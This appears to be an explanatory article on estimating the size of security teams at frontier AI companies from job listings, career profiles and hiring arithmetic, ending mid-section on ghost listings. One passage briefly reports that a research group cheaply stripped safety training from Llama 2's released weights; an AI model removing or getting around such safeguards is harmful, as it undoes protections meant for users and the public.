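# Estimating the size of security teams at frontier AI companies from job listings and professional profiles

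## What is being counted, and why outsiders have to estimate it

Frontier AI companies, which train the most capable artificial intelligence models, employ security teams to protect their computers, offices and models from thieves and spies. The companies rarely disclose how many people do this work, so outsiders have to estimate the number, mostly from the jobs the companies advertise and the career profiles their employees post on LinkedIn and similar sites.

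Five companies attract most of the interest. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are independent. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, and Meta's AI laboratory is a department of the company that runs Facebook. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, became part of the rocket maker SpaceX in a merger early in 2026. It changed its name to SpaceXAI in July, as Moon reported in *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026), but most people still call it xAI. SpaceX went public in June and was in merger talks with Tesla by late November, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX + Tesla, the Mega-Merger Roadmap*.

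A laboratory inside a larger firm can rely on the parent's staff, which makes its security team harder to count. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) found that DeepMind's advertisements reveal little about how it sells its models, because Google's existing sales organisation sells them. Google may also supply DeepMind's security engineers and guards, in which case they may be missing from DeepMind's advertisements.

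### What a security team does

Detection and response engineers write software that searches records of logins, program launches and file transfers for signs of an intruder. When an alarm turns out to be real, they lock the intruder out and trace which machines and files the intruder reached.

Other engineers try to make break-ins hard. Infrastructure security covers the machines, networks and software on which the company runs, and identity security covers who may log in to what. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024), a talk by a former member of Anthropic's security team, lists what an AI laboratory has to guard: developers' computers, email and shared documents, the machines that process training data and train the models, the code, the services that customers use, and the large amount of outside software that all of this runs on. Identity is often the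 weak point. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ took source code and 71,000 employee usernames and passwords from the chip maker Nvidia, and Ladish says the group got in entirely by tricking people.

A frontier AI company's most valuable asset is its model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies the files has the model and can get around the restraints the company built in. Ladish's research group stripped the safety training from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had released, for a few hundred dollars. Staff who protect weights work to reduce the number of people and machines that can read the files and to detect large transfers as they start to leave the network.

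Insider-risk investigators look for threats from employees, contractors and suppliers who already have access. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese business-news site, describes the job advertisements in some detail. OpenAI's senior global security investigator is to run months-long inquiries, using evidence from logs, digital forensics, access records and interviews, and to vet the company's hardware, software and suppliers. The advertisement asks for at least eight years' experience, while an early-2024 OpenAI advertisement for an ordinary insider-risk investigator asked for three. Anthropic splits the work between a threat-intelligence engineer, who tracks hacking groups that target AI laboratories and cloud servers, and an internal-risk role whose holder conducts sensitive interviews with staff.

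Physical security covers doors, guards, visitors and staff safety. OpenAI screens off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles and keeps private and public meeting rooms in separate areas, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), a summary of Financial Times reporting. A veteran of nearly 24 years at the FBI has run OpenAI's corporate security since August 2025. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

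### Why the number interests outsiders

In October 2026 US authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in a company conference room. The Justice Department alleges that the engineer was in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family (Ma, 2026, *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*). Weeks later Jensen Huang lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to an affair with a woman whom US officials believe Chinese intelligence had recruited. China denies this, Huang has told House committee leaders that he does not believe she was a spy, and Nvidia's board does not think company secrets leaked. The case led reporters to examine how AI companies protect themselves, and much of what the public knows about their security teams dates from the weeks that followed.

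Governments have worried about the same thing for longer. *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (IANS, 2026), a wire account of a New York Times investigation, also lists Russia, Persian Gulf states and corporate competitors among the spies. It reports that the Trump administration has disbanded a Justice and Commerce Department strike force against technology theft. If the government does less, more depends on the companies' own staff. In the filing for its November stock market listing, Anthropic warned investors about people who apply for jobs under false identities, and about states and competitors that might pressure employees after they join.

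Ladish uses a scale from the research institute RAND that runs from Level 1, basic defences against stray individuals, to Level 5, defences that could hold off the most capable states when they badly want something. In February 2024, Ladish guessed that most AI laboratories were between Levels 2 and 3, which would make them safe from most opportunists, less safe from a well-funded criminal group, and not at all safe from a determined state. Ladish also roughly guessed that Level 5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. Outsiders can't inspect a company's defences directly or see its budget, but staffing is one of the few inputs they can estimate from public information.

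Headcount is still a crude measure, and it is most informative for very small teams. A team of three, for example, cannot keep one person monitoring alarms around the clock, because covering the 168 hours in a week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, even before allowing for illness and holidays. Headcount is much less informative for larger teams. A team of 200 may be spread thin across a huge company or spend its time on customer paperwork, while a team of 60 may have hardened the few systems that hold the model weights.

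The companies talk about security without giving the size of their security teams. In reply to the Financial Times, OpenAI called protecting its technology, data and people a matter of national importance, and Anthropic mentioned strict vetting, access controls and monitoring for insider risk. Neither reply, as Constantin reports them, gives a figure. Presumably the companies see little to gain from publishing one, since it would help attackers judge their defences and help rivals who recruit from the same small pool of experienced people.

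The exception is Ladish's recollection that in 2022 Anthropic's entire security team was two part-time people, Ladish and a colleague. By February 2024 it was "a few dozen", with plans to double soon, but Ladish had left the company in 2022 and gave this later figure as an outsider's understanding. That figure is also nearly three years old, and the company is much larger now.

### A working definition

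A count of the people who work on security at any AI company needs a rule for whom to include, because reasonable rules can give very different numbers.

*Core security staff* are employees whose main job is protecting the company's own systems, model weights, data, people or premises. *Security-adjacent staff* do some of that work as part of another job. Examples include an engineer who runs the company's servers and also applies security updates, and an IT specialist who manages employee accounts. Anyone who counts the two groups together should say so, since security-adjacent staff spend only a fraction of their time on protection.

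Four groups fall outside both categories, although their job titles often suggest otherwise. Safety researchers study whether models behave as intended, not whether someone can steal them. Trust-and-safety staff police the company's customers. Other researchers test how good the models are at hacking to judge how dangerous a release would be, and they normally run those tests on practice systems rather than the company's own network. The last group builds or sells security products that protect the people who buy them.

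The word "own" is the main test in the definition, and it is needed because companies use the same terms for core security work and for trust and safety work. The threat-intelligence engineer in Anthropic's advertisement watches for hackers who want to get into Anthropic, and so belongs to the core. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes a "Threat Intelligence team" that finds and cuts off people who use Claude to attack others, which is trust and safety work. "Red team" can also mean either employees who attack the company's network to find its weaknesses or employees who try to get a model to misbehave.

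Some people are hard to classify. According to a July 2025 article on the industry site Design & Reuse, OpenAI had a chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, and a vice president of security products, Matt Knight. Going by titles alone, Stuckey ran core staff and Knight did not. But Knight was leading an effort to turn OpenAI's models into cyber defence tools and worked closely with Stuckey, so some of the people on that effort may well have been defending OpenAI itself. The definition classifies each person by their main job, which an outsider will sometimes have to guess.

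A small invented company with 600 employees shows how much hangs on this.

| Group | Staff | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Detection and response | 8 | Core |
| Infrastructure and identity security | 9 | Core |
| Protection of model weights | 4 | Core |
| Insider-risk investigation | 3 | Core |
| Physical security | 6 | Core |
| Server and IT engineers with some security duties | 24 | Security-adjacent |
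| Safety researchers | 40 | Left out |
| Trust-and-safety staff | 45 | Left out |
| Testers of models' hacking ability | 10 | Left out |
| Security-product staff | 15 | Left out |

The core comes to 30 people, or 5% of the company, but the total depends on the definition of security, even when everyone counts correctly. Someone who counts only computer security will leave out the six people who look after the premises and report 24. Adding all the adjacent staff to the core gives 54, while adding them in proportion to their time, if each spends about a quarter of the week on security, gives 36. A journalist who includes everyone whose work has to do with "safety and security" will report 164, more than a quarter of the company and nearly seven times the lowest figure.

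Searching job titles doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose the word "security" appears in the titles of the 15 product staff and of every core employee except the three investigators, whose titles mention only "internal risk". The search returns 42 people, 40% more than the core team of 30, and still misses the investigators, whose job is to catch spies.

### Stock and flow

Even with the definition fixed, job advertisements and profiles measure different things. A headcount is a stock, the number of people employed on a given date. Hiring is a flow, a number of people per month or year. Simple arithmetic connects them:

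headcount at the end of the year = headcount at the start + hires − departures

Transfers from other departments count as hires here, and transfers out count as departures. If the invented company starts the year with 30 core staff, hires 14 and loses 4, it ends with 40. An outsider who knows only about the 14 hires cannot work out the team's size at the start or end of the year.

Profiles are evidence of a team's current size because they belong to people who already work at the company, while job advertisements are evidence only of future hiring. Denain and Hutcheson point out that 20 openings might mean a large team that is growing or a team that does not exist yet, and that a single advertisement may produce one hire, ten hires or none.

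Ladish's figures allow a rough calculation if "a few dozen" is taken to mean 36. A team of 36 that aims to double within a year has to hire 36 people, plus replacements for anyone who leaves. A team of 36 that aims to stay the same size, and loses a tenth of its members each year, has to hire three or four. The first team would advertise about ten times as many jobs over the year, though both started at the same size. Outsiders therefore can't use a fixed multiplier to estimate staff from openings, because the multiplier depends on how fast the team is growing, which is usually one of the things they want to find out.

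Journalists easily confuse the number of people hired with the number employed. The figure that appeared most often in the November coverage was 33 counterintelligence hires at Anthropic so far in 2026, which doesn't show how many such people the company already had or how many have left.

The equation is still useful for checking one source against the other. If profiles put the core team at 30 in January and 40 in December, and the advertisements suggest about 14 hires, then about four people left, which is believable. If the advertisements suggest 50 hires, something is wrong. Either 40 people left a team that never had many more than 40, or many of the advertised jobs went unfilled, or many of the new staff have no public profile.

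## Counting security openings in job listings

To count a company's security openings, an outsider has to collect its listings, merge those that advertise the same job, and decide which jobs are core security. The choices made at each step can change the total a great deal. In May 2026, one job board showed 23 security openings at Anthropic, while another showed five at about the same time.

### Collecting the listings

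Most AI companies rent the software behind their careers pages, called an applicant tracking system, which publishes listings, takes in applications and follows candidates through interviews. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI use Greenhouse, and OpenAI uses Ashby. Both systems have a public feed from which a program can read all of a company's current listings as structured data. The feeds let employers show the listings on their own websites, but anyone else can read them too. According to Greenhouse's *Job Board API*, the manual for its feed, only programs that submit applications need an access key. Ashby's *Job Postings API* describes a similar feed with somewhat different contents.

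| Field | Greenhouse | Ashby |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Yes | Yes |
| Department | Yes, on request | Yes, and the immediate team |
| Location | One text field, which may name several cities | A main location and a list of secondary ones |
| Full description | Yes, on request | Yes |
| Number for the job behind the listing | Yes | No |
| Dates | First published and last updated | Last published |

Anthropic published its *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* listing (2025) in January 2025 and last updated it on 21 August 2026. The update was probably part of a bulk edit, because Anthropic updated its *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Cyber Harm* (2026) and *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026) listings within the same minute. The August date therefore does not show that the company was hiring more urgently.

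Ashby gives only the date an employer last published a listing, so an old listing looks new if the employer takes it down and reposts it. Dates on outside job boards are even less reliable. Fast AI Jobs' *Anthropic · Security Engineer* dates the application security job to 26 May 2026, sixteen months after Anthropic first published a listing with that title.

Both feeds contain only current listings. To count the security jobs a company advertised over a year, an outsider has to save a copy every day or week, or find somebody who did. The job-alert service FirstIn keeps such an archive. Its page *OpenAI hiring trends* counted 749 open OpenAI jobs on 21 August 2026 and 55 that the company had filled or withdrawn.

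Listings from companies without a feed take more work to collect. *Coverage roster*, a list used for a June 2026 count of jobs at AI safety organisations, shows eight organisations whose listings came from feeds and four whose listings still had to be collected by hand, because they post on general-purpose tools such as Notion and Airtable. Meta presents the same problem on a much larger scale. It advertises on its own careers site, so an outsider has to copy the listings or write a program for that site.

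### Merging duplicates

A distinct opening is one job to be filled, however many listings advertise it. Greenhouse makes duplicates fairly easy to merge because each listing for a particular job has both a listing number and a job number. If a company advertises the same job separately in San Francisco and London, the listing numbers differ but the job number is the same, so an outsider can count openings by counting distinct job numbers. Listings with no job number are what Greenhouse calls prospect posts, which invite people to send in a CV for no particular job. These should be left out of the count.

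Ashby's manual describes no job number, so an outsider has to compare titles, teams and descriptions to spot duplicate OpenAI listings. Ashby does let an employer put several locations in one listing, which avoids some duplicates. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* listing, for example, covers San Francisco, New York, Seattle and remote work in the United States. But duplicates still appear on the company's own site. OpenAI's *Principal Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* has two web addresses there. Both pages give the same four locations, with only the remote one worded differently, and have the same opening paragraphs.

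Outside job boards often split a job that the employer lists once into several listings. One board lists OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Application Security* (2026) once for San Francisco and once for New York, with the same date and text, so OpenAI appears to have two openings. The Ladders' *186 Job Openings at Anthropic* does the same with a "Security Controls Assurance Lead", but its two entries have different summaries, apparently written by the board, so a program that looks for matching text would miss the duplicate. The safest method is to count from the company's own feed and use the boards only to find listings that the feed has since dropped.

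Splitting a listing by city can give misleading results. SpaceXAI's *Infrastructure Security Engineer* (2026) lists Austin, London, New York, Palo Alto and Washington. A job board that split it by city would show five jobs, including one in London, although the company requires applicants to live in the San Francisco Bay Area or be willing to move there.

Some pairs of listings could still be either one opening or two. In May 2026, *Anthropic Jobs*, a page on a board for AI security work, showed a "Senior Software Security Engineer" in San Francisco and another in London. Anthropic may have wanted one person in either city or one in each. The job number would probably settle it, but the board doesn't show one, so both totals should be reported.

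Reposts are also hard to count. A company may close a listing and advertise the job again under a new number because nobody suitable applied, or because it filled the job and wants to hire another person for the same role. Outsiders usually can't tell which happened. A reasonable rule is to merge the listings if their text is nearly the same and the second appears within a few weeks of the first coming down, and to report how many such merges the count includes.

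Merging corrects only for one job with several listings. A single listing can also cover several jobs. In its insider-threat listing, OpenAI invites both mid-level and senior candidates, which suggests that it might hire more than one person. The number of openings can also differ from the number of hires because of evergreen listings, which companies keep open indefinitely, and ghost listings, for jobs that nobody intends to fill.

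### Deciding which openings count

Job titles are the quickest guide, but they mislead in both directions. OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* has "cybersecurity" in the title, but the job is to stop customers from using OpenAI's models for cyberattacks. The insider-threat engineer looks for people inside OpenAI who abuse their access or steal its intellectual property. Both listings mention detection and attackers' methods, but only the insider-threat engineer counts as core security staff, because the word "own" in that definition limits it to people who protect the company itself.

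Anthropic's analysts are also easy to miscount as security staff. The "Cyber Harm" analyst needs experience in exploit development or malware analysis, as a member of the security team might, but reviews flagged customer activity and enforces Anthropic's usage policies. The "Access Controls & Identity" analyst has the same "Safeguards Enforcement Analyst" title, although the name suggests managing staff logins. Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) counted 32 Anthropic openings on 15 July for people who would prevent misuse of its models, including specialists in nuclear weapons, explosives, financial scams and cybercrime. None of the 32 is a core security job, although all of them could accurately be described as keeping people safe from AI.

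A listing's department is a better guide than its title to whether the job is on the security team. Greenhouse lists Anthropic's "Cyber Harm" analyst under "Safeguards (Trust & Safety)" and its application security engineer under "Security". OpenAI likewise lists its insider-threat engineer under Security and its cybersecurity risk researcher under Safety Systems. Its *Security Preparedness Lead, Coding Agents* (2026) is also under Safety Systems, despite the word "Security" in its title.

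Sorting listings by department causes fewer errors, but still some. OpenAI's Security team advertised for a "Forward Deployed Security Engineer" in Washington in May 2026, according to Fast AI Jobs' *OpenAI · Security Engineer*. Forward-deployed engineers at AI companies normally help customers use the product, so this one may protect customers' systems more than OpenAI's. Guards and investigators may work in a department for offices or legal affairs instead of security. The xAI infrastructure engineer belongs to "Information Security" but may also work on the X social network and its payments service, X Money. That engineer counts as core staff for the company, but the listing doesn't make clear whether the job should count towards the protection of its AI models.

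The best method is to filter the listings by department, search the remaining ones for words such as "investigator", "insider" and "physical security", and read the duties in every listing that either step finds. This takes an afternoon for companies of this size.

Going by titles and the definition of core staff, 12 of the 23 entries on *Anthropic Jobs* are fairly clearly core. They include jobs in detection and response, corporate security, hardware security and application security, and both of the Senior Software Security Engineers. Nine are not core. They are mostly researchers who test or train models on hacking, plus a policy manager, a product engineer, an architect who works with customers and a research fellowship. The "Threat Collections Engineer" and the "Technical Cyber Threat Investigator" could go either way, since Anthropic uses threat intelligence terms both for defending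 itself and for policing its customers. The total ranges from 11, if the two senior engineers are one opening and neither doubtful job counts, to 14, if the senior engineers are separate openings and both doubtful jobs count.

A search for "security" in the 23 titles would return 15 listings, ten of which are core. It would miss two core listings, one for the manager of the Detection and Response team and one for the manager for governance, risk and compliance, whose title contains only the abbreviation "GRC". *Precision* is the share of results that are core, here 10 of 15, or 67%. *Recall* is the share of core listings that the search finds, here 10 of 12, or 83%. Because the two kinds of error partly cancel, the search's total of 15 is only three above the true figure of 12, even though it gets seven listings wrong.

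### Classifying by machine

A researcher can read every listing from one company on one day, but needs a program to classify ten years of archived listings. Nobody appears to have published such a program for security jobs at AI companies, but *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), shows what building one involves. Subbu Rathinam and Kinoshita wanted to separate people who build AI systems from the much larger number who only use them.

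The initial sample was 56,000 American job postings, some drawn at random from all postings and the rest at random from those that mentioned AI or machine learning. Experts read 1,023 of them and marked 230 as AI development. They marked a posting this way if the job clearly contributed directly to building AI systems, or if it might contribute directly and clearly needed technical AI skills.

A thousand examples are too few to cover every kind of job, so the researchers wrote more than 60 rules that each gave a posting a rough label. Some rules looked for phrases such as "build machine learning pipelines", and others used a language model to answer a question about the duties. A program learned from where the rough labels matched or differed and gave each of 50,000 postings a provisional label. The researchers then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the provisional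 labels.

They tested the model on 108 further postings that they had labelled by hand. It found 43 of the 45 AI development jobs, a recall of 95.6%, and wrongly classified seven of the other 63 as AI development jobs, for a precision of 86%. (The report's results table swaps the 45 and the 63, but its percentages are consistent only with the figures given here.) Because the test set is small, the true precision on postings like these could be anywhere from about 74% to 93%, by a standard calculation.

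The mix of postings matters even more than the margin. About four in ten of the test postings were AI development jobs, and few careers pages have a share of security jobs that high. Suppose a page has 500 listings, 15 of them core security, and a classifier has the same error rates as CSET's. It would find 14 of the 15 and wrongly accept 11% of the other 485, which is about 54. Only about a fifth of its 68 results would be right. In practice it would do better, because listings for lawyers and sales staff are easy to reject. Most postings must have been easy for CSET's model to reject too, since it accepted only 0.3% of the 484.6 million to which the researchers applied it. Still, a classifier's precision on a balanced test is a poor guide to its precision on a real careers page. To measure that, researchers would have to test it on a random sample of the listings they want to count.

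CSET's model identifies jobs developing AI, so it would not work for security jobs as it stands, but its two questions adapt easily. For security, they would be whether the job needs security skills and whether its main purpose is to protect the company itself. As in CSET's rule, a clear yes to the second question should be enough, because requiring technical skills would wrongly exclude guards. CSET's results also favor classifying jobs by their duties rather than their occupations. Only 52% of postings for data scientists were AI development jobs, and CSET's older method, which relied on occupations alone, counted 80 million AI postings where the new one counted 1.6 million.

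### A worked example

In an invented example, an outsider searches a company's job feed and two job boards for anything to do with security, threats or risk, and finds 60 listings.

| Step | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Raw listings | | 60 |
| Copies on outside job boards | 11 | 49 |
| General invitations with no job behind them | 2 | 47 |
| Extra listings of the same job for other cities | 12 | 35 |
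| Reposts under a new number | 3 | 32 |
| Trust-and-safety jobs | 8 | 24 |
| Safety researchers and testers of models' hacking ability | 5 | 19 |
| Jobs on security products for customers | 4 | 15 |
| Infrastructure and IT jobs with some security duties | 3 | 12 |

The company has 12 distinct core openings, a fifth of the 60 raw listings. Merging duplicates without classifying the jobs would give a count of 32, while classifying them without merging duplicates would give 24 if each core job were listed twice on average.

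Two of the exclusions depend on judgment. The total would rise from 12 to 15 if the three reposts were core security jobs and represented new vacancies, or if a closer reading showed that the three infrastructure jobs were mainly about security. If both were true, it would be 18. Publishing "12 to 18, depending on reposts and mixed roles" would be more useful than publishing "12", which would hide this uncertainty.

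### What the published counts cover

Several people have counted AI companies' job listings, but mostly to learn about business strategy. The most careful count is an Epoch AI study by Denain and Hutcheson, who collected open roles at companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind in early March 2026, sorted them by function and compared the shares with a year earlier. Sales and related work had grown from 17% to 31% of openings at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI, while research made up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. The study gives no number or share for security. However, OpenAI's 21 chip design openings were 3% of its listings, which implies a total of roughly 700 that can be used to calculate security's share.

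For *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, Lindsay had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, read the careers pages of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI and sort the openings by department, apparently over the winter holiday of 2025–26. One category, "Safety/Security", combines AI safety, trust and safety, and security engineering. Lindsay does not say how many of these openings were in security, but there must have been some, because Lindsay remarks that OpenAI's hiring in this category was for traditional security rather than AI safety.

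Sorting job listings by type may not be reliable enough for a small category. Lindsay reports that DeepMind was the only one of the three companies with openings for hardware and chips, but also cites OpenAI's hiring of camera and connectivity engineers to predict that it will release a device. Only a couple of months later, Denain and Hutcheson found 15 OpenAI openings for a consumer device and 21 for chips.

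The largest count is *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, a website that collected 3,156 openings at 25 companies in May 2026 and divided them into 14 categories, none of which is security. The nearest is "Trust & Safety", with 58 openings at OpenAI and 48 at Anthropic, but the site doesn't explain where a detection engineer or an investigator would go. Some of those jobs may be in that category and others in "Model Infrastructure", so adding up the categories that sound protective would include many jobs that aren't core security and might still leave out some that are.

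Thinknum's *OpenAI salary data reveals new strategic focus on AI Safety and Security*, an undated post from a firm that sells data to investors, comes closer. It separates Security from Safety Systems among OpenAI's 451 listings at the time, names both among the largest groups, and reports average advertised pay of $407,500 in Security. It does not give the number of jobs in either group.

The 33 counterintelligence hires at Anthropic reported in November's news coverage may belong in this list too. The figure comes from Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm that collects both job listings and career profiles. Ma describes 33 employees hired in 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. Huxiu gives the same numbers for Anthropic and a rise from nine to 22 at OpenAI, but its Chinese wording could mean either hires or advertised jobs. If Revelio counted advertisements, the 33 are the total openings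 over most of a year, and some may not have led to a hire. They would also cover only one part of security work.

### Counts for each company

Only two of the five companies have a published, dated count of security openings, and in both cases it comes from outside job boards.

| Company | Published count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 23 in May 2026 (*Anthropic Jobs*) | Anything related to security, including research and policy |
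| Anthropic | 5 in late May 2026 (Fast AI Jobs) | "Security Engineer" roles only |
| OpenAI | 9 on 21 May 2026 (Fast AI Jobs) | "Security Engineer" roles only |
| Google DeepMind | None | |
| xAI | None | |
| Meta | None | |

The best available figure for Anthropic is 11 to 14 core security openings, based on sorting the 23 listings by title. This is probably too low, because the job board specialises in cybersecurity and lists no guards, other physical security staff or insider-risk investigators. Percentages on the May website imply that Anthropic had about 430 openings at the time, so core security made up around 3% of them.

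OpenAI's nine openings include the forward-deployed engineer in Washington, so eight may be a more accurate count for that job title. But the title is narrow. The same board listed five openings at Anthropic, while a reading of the other list gives about 12. If the board missed the same proportion at OpenAI, the company had around 20 core openings in May. This is a guess from a single comparison, useful mainly as a warning against treating nine as the total.

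No dated count of security openings exists for DeepMind or xAI, though anyone could make one from their Greenhouse feeds. The May website's percentages suggest that DeepMind had only about 67 openings in total and xAI about 250, few enough for one person to read in a day. A DeepMind count would miss any jobs that Google advertises on its own careers site. xAI's infrastructure security job, open since March, shows that the company was recruiting for its security team, but not how many people it wanted.

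Meta's security openings are the hardest to count among the five companies. There is no published total, and the company's security staff also protect Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The listings on its careers site would mostly be for jobs protecting those services, and an outsider would have to work out from each description whether the job related to the AI laboratory.

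## From openings to headcount, and the problem of evergreen listings

A company with 40 security openings might employ fewer than 100 security staff or more than 350. To estimate headcount from openings, an outsider also has to estimate how fast the team is growing, how many people leave it each year and how long it takes to fill a job. AI companies do not normally publish these figures for their security teams.

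### The formula

Suppose a security team has H members, grows by a fraction g over a year, and loses a fraction s of its members in the same year. The company has to hire gH people to enlarge the team and sH to replace those who leave, or (g + s)H in all.

The openings give another way to count the same hires. If the company has V distinct openings at any time, and each takes T years to fill, it hires V / T people a year. With 40 openings that take three months each (T = 0.25), it fills the whole set four times over in a year, which makes 160 hires. The two counts must agree, so

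V / T = (g + s)H

and therefore

H = V / ((g + s)T)

The table applies this to three invented teams that each have 40 openings and lose 15% of their members a year.

| Yearly growth | g + s | Time to fill (T) | Hires a year | Team size (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.15 | 0.25 | 160 | 139 |
| 30% | 0.45 | 0.25 | 160 | 356 |
| 200% | 2.15 | 0.20 | 200 | 93 |

The teams growing by 100% and by 30% have identical careers pages and hire the same 160 people a year. The doubling team has 139 members and needs 139 hires for growth and 21 to replace leavers. A team growing by only 30% must be much larger to need as many hires. With 356 members, it needs 107 for growth and 53 to replace leavers. Each opening therefore corresponds to about nine existing staff in the slow-growing team, three or four in the doubling team, and just over two in the team that is tripling.

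For the same reason, a jump in openings does not imply a jump in staff. Thinknum describes a 201% rise in OpenAI's listings over a year as headcount growth. But a team that loses 15% of its staff a year and raises its annual growth from 30% to 120% needs three times as many hires, so it has about three times as many openings before any of the extra people join.

The formula spreads a year's hires evenly over the year. A team that grows by the same percentage every month makes fewer of its hires early in the year, so 40 openings today imply a larger team than the formula estimates. If the three teams in the table grow this way, the estimates rise from 139 to about 174, from 356 to about 375, and from 93 to about 143. The correction is small for slow-growing teams but substantial for a team that is tripling.

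Two more quantities allow for openings that do not lead to exactly one hire. If q is the share of openings that are real, and k is the average number of people hired through each real one, then

H = Vqk / ((g + s)T)

With q = 0.8, the doubling team's estimate falls from 139 to 111. If each real opening also leads to 1.5 hires on average, it rises to 167.

### Growth

The growth rate affects the headcount estimate more than anything else, and the only published rates are for other kinds of staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports estimates by Zeki Data, a British firm that used public information to track 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. Research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind. Zeki leaves out managers and non-technical staff, so its figures would exclude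 guards and probably most investigators.

A security team can grow at a very different pace from the researchers it protects. If Ladish's figures are right, Anthropic's security team grew far faster than 152% a year between 2022 and early 2024. But a team that starts with two people can't keep up that pace for long, so using its early growth rate to estimate its present size from job openings would give a figure that is much too low.

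### Loss

The best source on departures is SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm's report on technology workers based on LinkedIn profiles. For each company, SignalFire took people who had joined at least two years earlier and calculated the share who stayed for two years. At Anthropic the share was 80%. If people left at the same rate in both years, about 89.4% (the square root of 0.80) stayed each year and nearly 11% left.

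| Company | Still there after two years | Yearly loss |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | 12% |
| OpenAI | 67% | 18% |
| Meta (whole company) | 64% | 20% |

These figures are easy to convert wrongly. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) describes the 80% as the retention rate for employees hired over the last two years. People hired at a steady pace over two years have been there for one year on average, so this description would imply that Anthropic loses about 20% a year, almost double the correct figure.

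Zeki's data allow a rough check on SignalFire's yearly loss rates of 11% at Anthropic and 18% at OpenAI. Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, and OpenAI hired 5.7. A company that makes *a* hires per departure and loses a share *s* of its staff each year grows by g = as − s, so s = g / (a − 1). This gives a yearly loss of 7% at Anthropic and 21% at OpenAI, not far from SignalFire's figures.

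The same calculation for DeepMind, with two hires per departure, gives 27% annual attrition, which is probably too high. DeepMind was hiring about 12 people per departure in 2023, and its 27% growth rate seems to be an average that includes those years of faster hiring. If DeepMind now loses 12% of its technical staff a year and hires two people for each one who leaves, that staff is growing by only 12% a year. For a security team with the same rates, 40 openings and a three-month time to fill would imply 667 people.

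None of these rates is specific to security. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that the people in SignalFire's sample joined between 2021 and early 2023. Anthropic had only its two part-timers on security in 2022, so its 80% retention rate describes almost no security staff. SignalFire left out xAI because it was too new, and could not separate Meta's AI laboratory from the rest of Meta on LinkedIn. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) cautions that Anthropic and OpenAI have been too small, for too short a time, for anyone to judge their retention well.

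Security staff may leave faster than their colleagues. In a 2026 survey of 1,800 people by ISACA, a professional association for security and IT audit staff, 52% said cybersecurity professionals were leaving their jobs because of stress, up from 47% a year earlier (Information Age, *AI attacks driving cybersecurity workers to the brink*, 2026). These figures measure opinion and can't be converted into a yearly departure rate. By contrast, SignalFire (2026) found that engineers at 12 large technology companies left at only about 9% a year, against 13% for sales and design staff. A range of 9% to 20% a year covers all the better evidence.

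The choice within that range matters little for a fast-growing team. With 40 openings, three months to fill them and 100% annual growth, a 9% annual loss gives an estimated headcount of 147 and a 20% loss gives 133. For a team that is not growing, the same rates give 1,778 and 800.

### Time to fill

Security jobs often take months to fill. In ISACA's *State of Cybersecurity 2025-2026* (2025), a survey of more than 3,800 security professionals, 39% said hiring took three to six months for jobs above entry level, and 38% said the same of entry-level jobs. SANS Institute's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), which summarises a security training company's survey of 947 managers and recruiters, reports that 55% of senior hires take six months or longer.

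AI companies mostly want senior people (the OpenAI investigator role requires eight years' experience), so T = 0.25 may be too short for them. Setting T to 0.5 halves every estimate, and the estimate for the doubling team falls from 139 people to 70. But AI companies pay far more than the average employer in these surveys, which should help them hire faster. A reasonable range for T is three to six months.

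An outsider can do better by saving a company's job feed every week and tracking how long each security listing stays up. The average is a fair estimate of T, although some listings disappear because the company gave up on hiring. The average age of the listings open today is a poor substitute because a single snapshot contains too many slow ones. A listing that stays up for a year is far more likely to be open on any given day than one that stays up for a month.

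The number of openings also varies with the season and the economy. CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), from a security recruitment firm, counted 235,786 American security postings in the first nine months of 2026, 26% fewer than in the same months of 2025. The 2025 total was 31% higher than the 2024 total. Over the three years to 2025, July postings were on average 22% above a typical month's, and November postings 26% below. If AI companies follow that pattern, an outsider who counts in July will estimate a team 65% larger than one who counts in November, so it is safer to average over several months.

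### Ghost listings

Estimates of the share of job listings with no real job to fill, known as ghost listings, range from under 2% to half, partly because researchers define the term differently.

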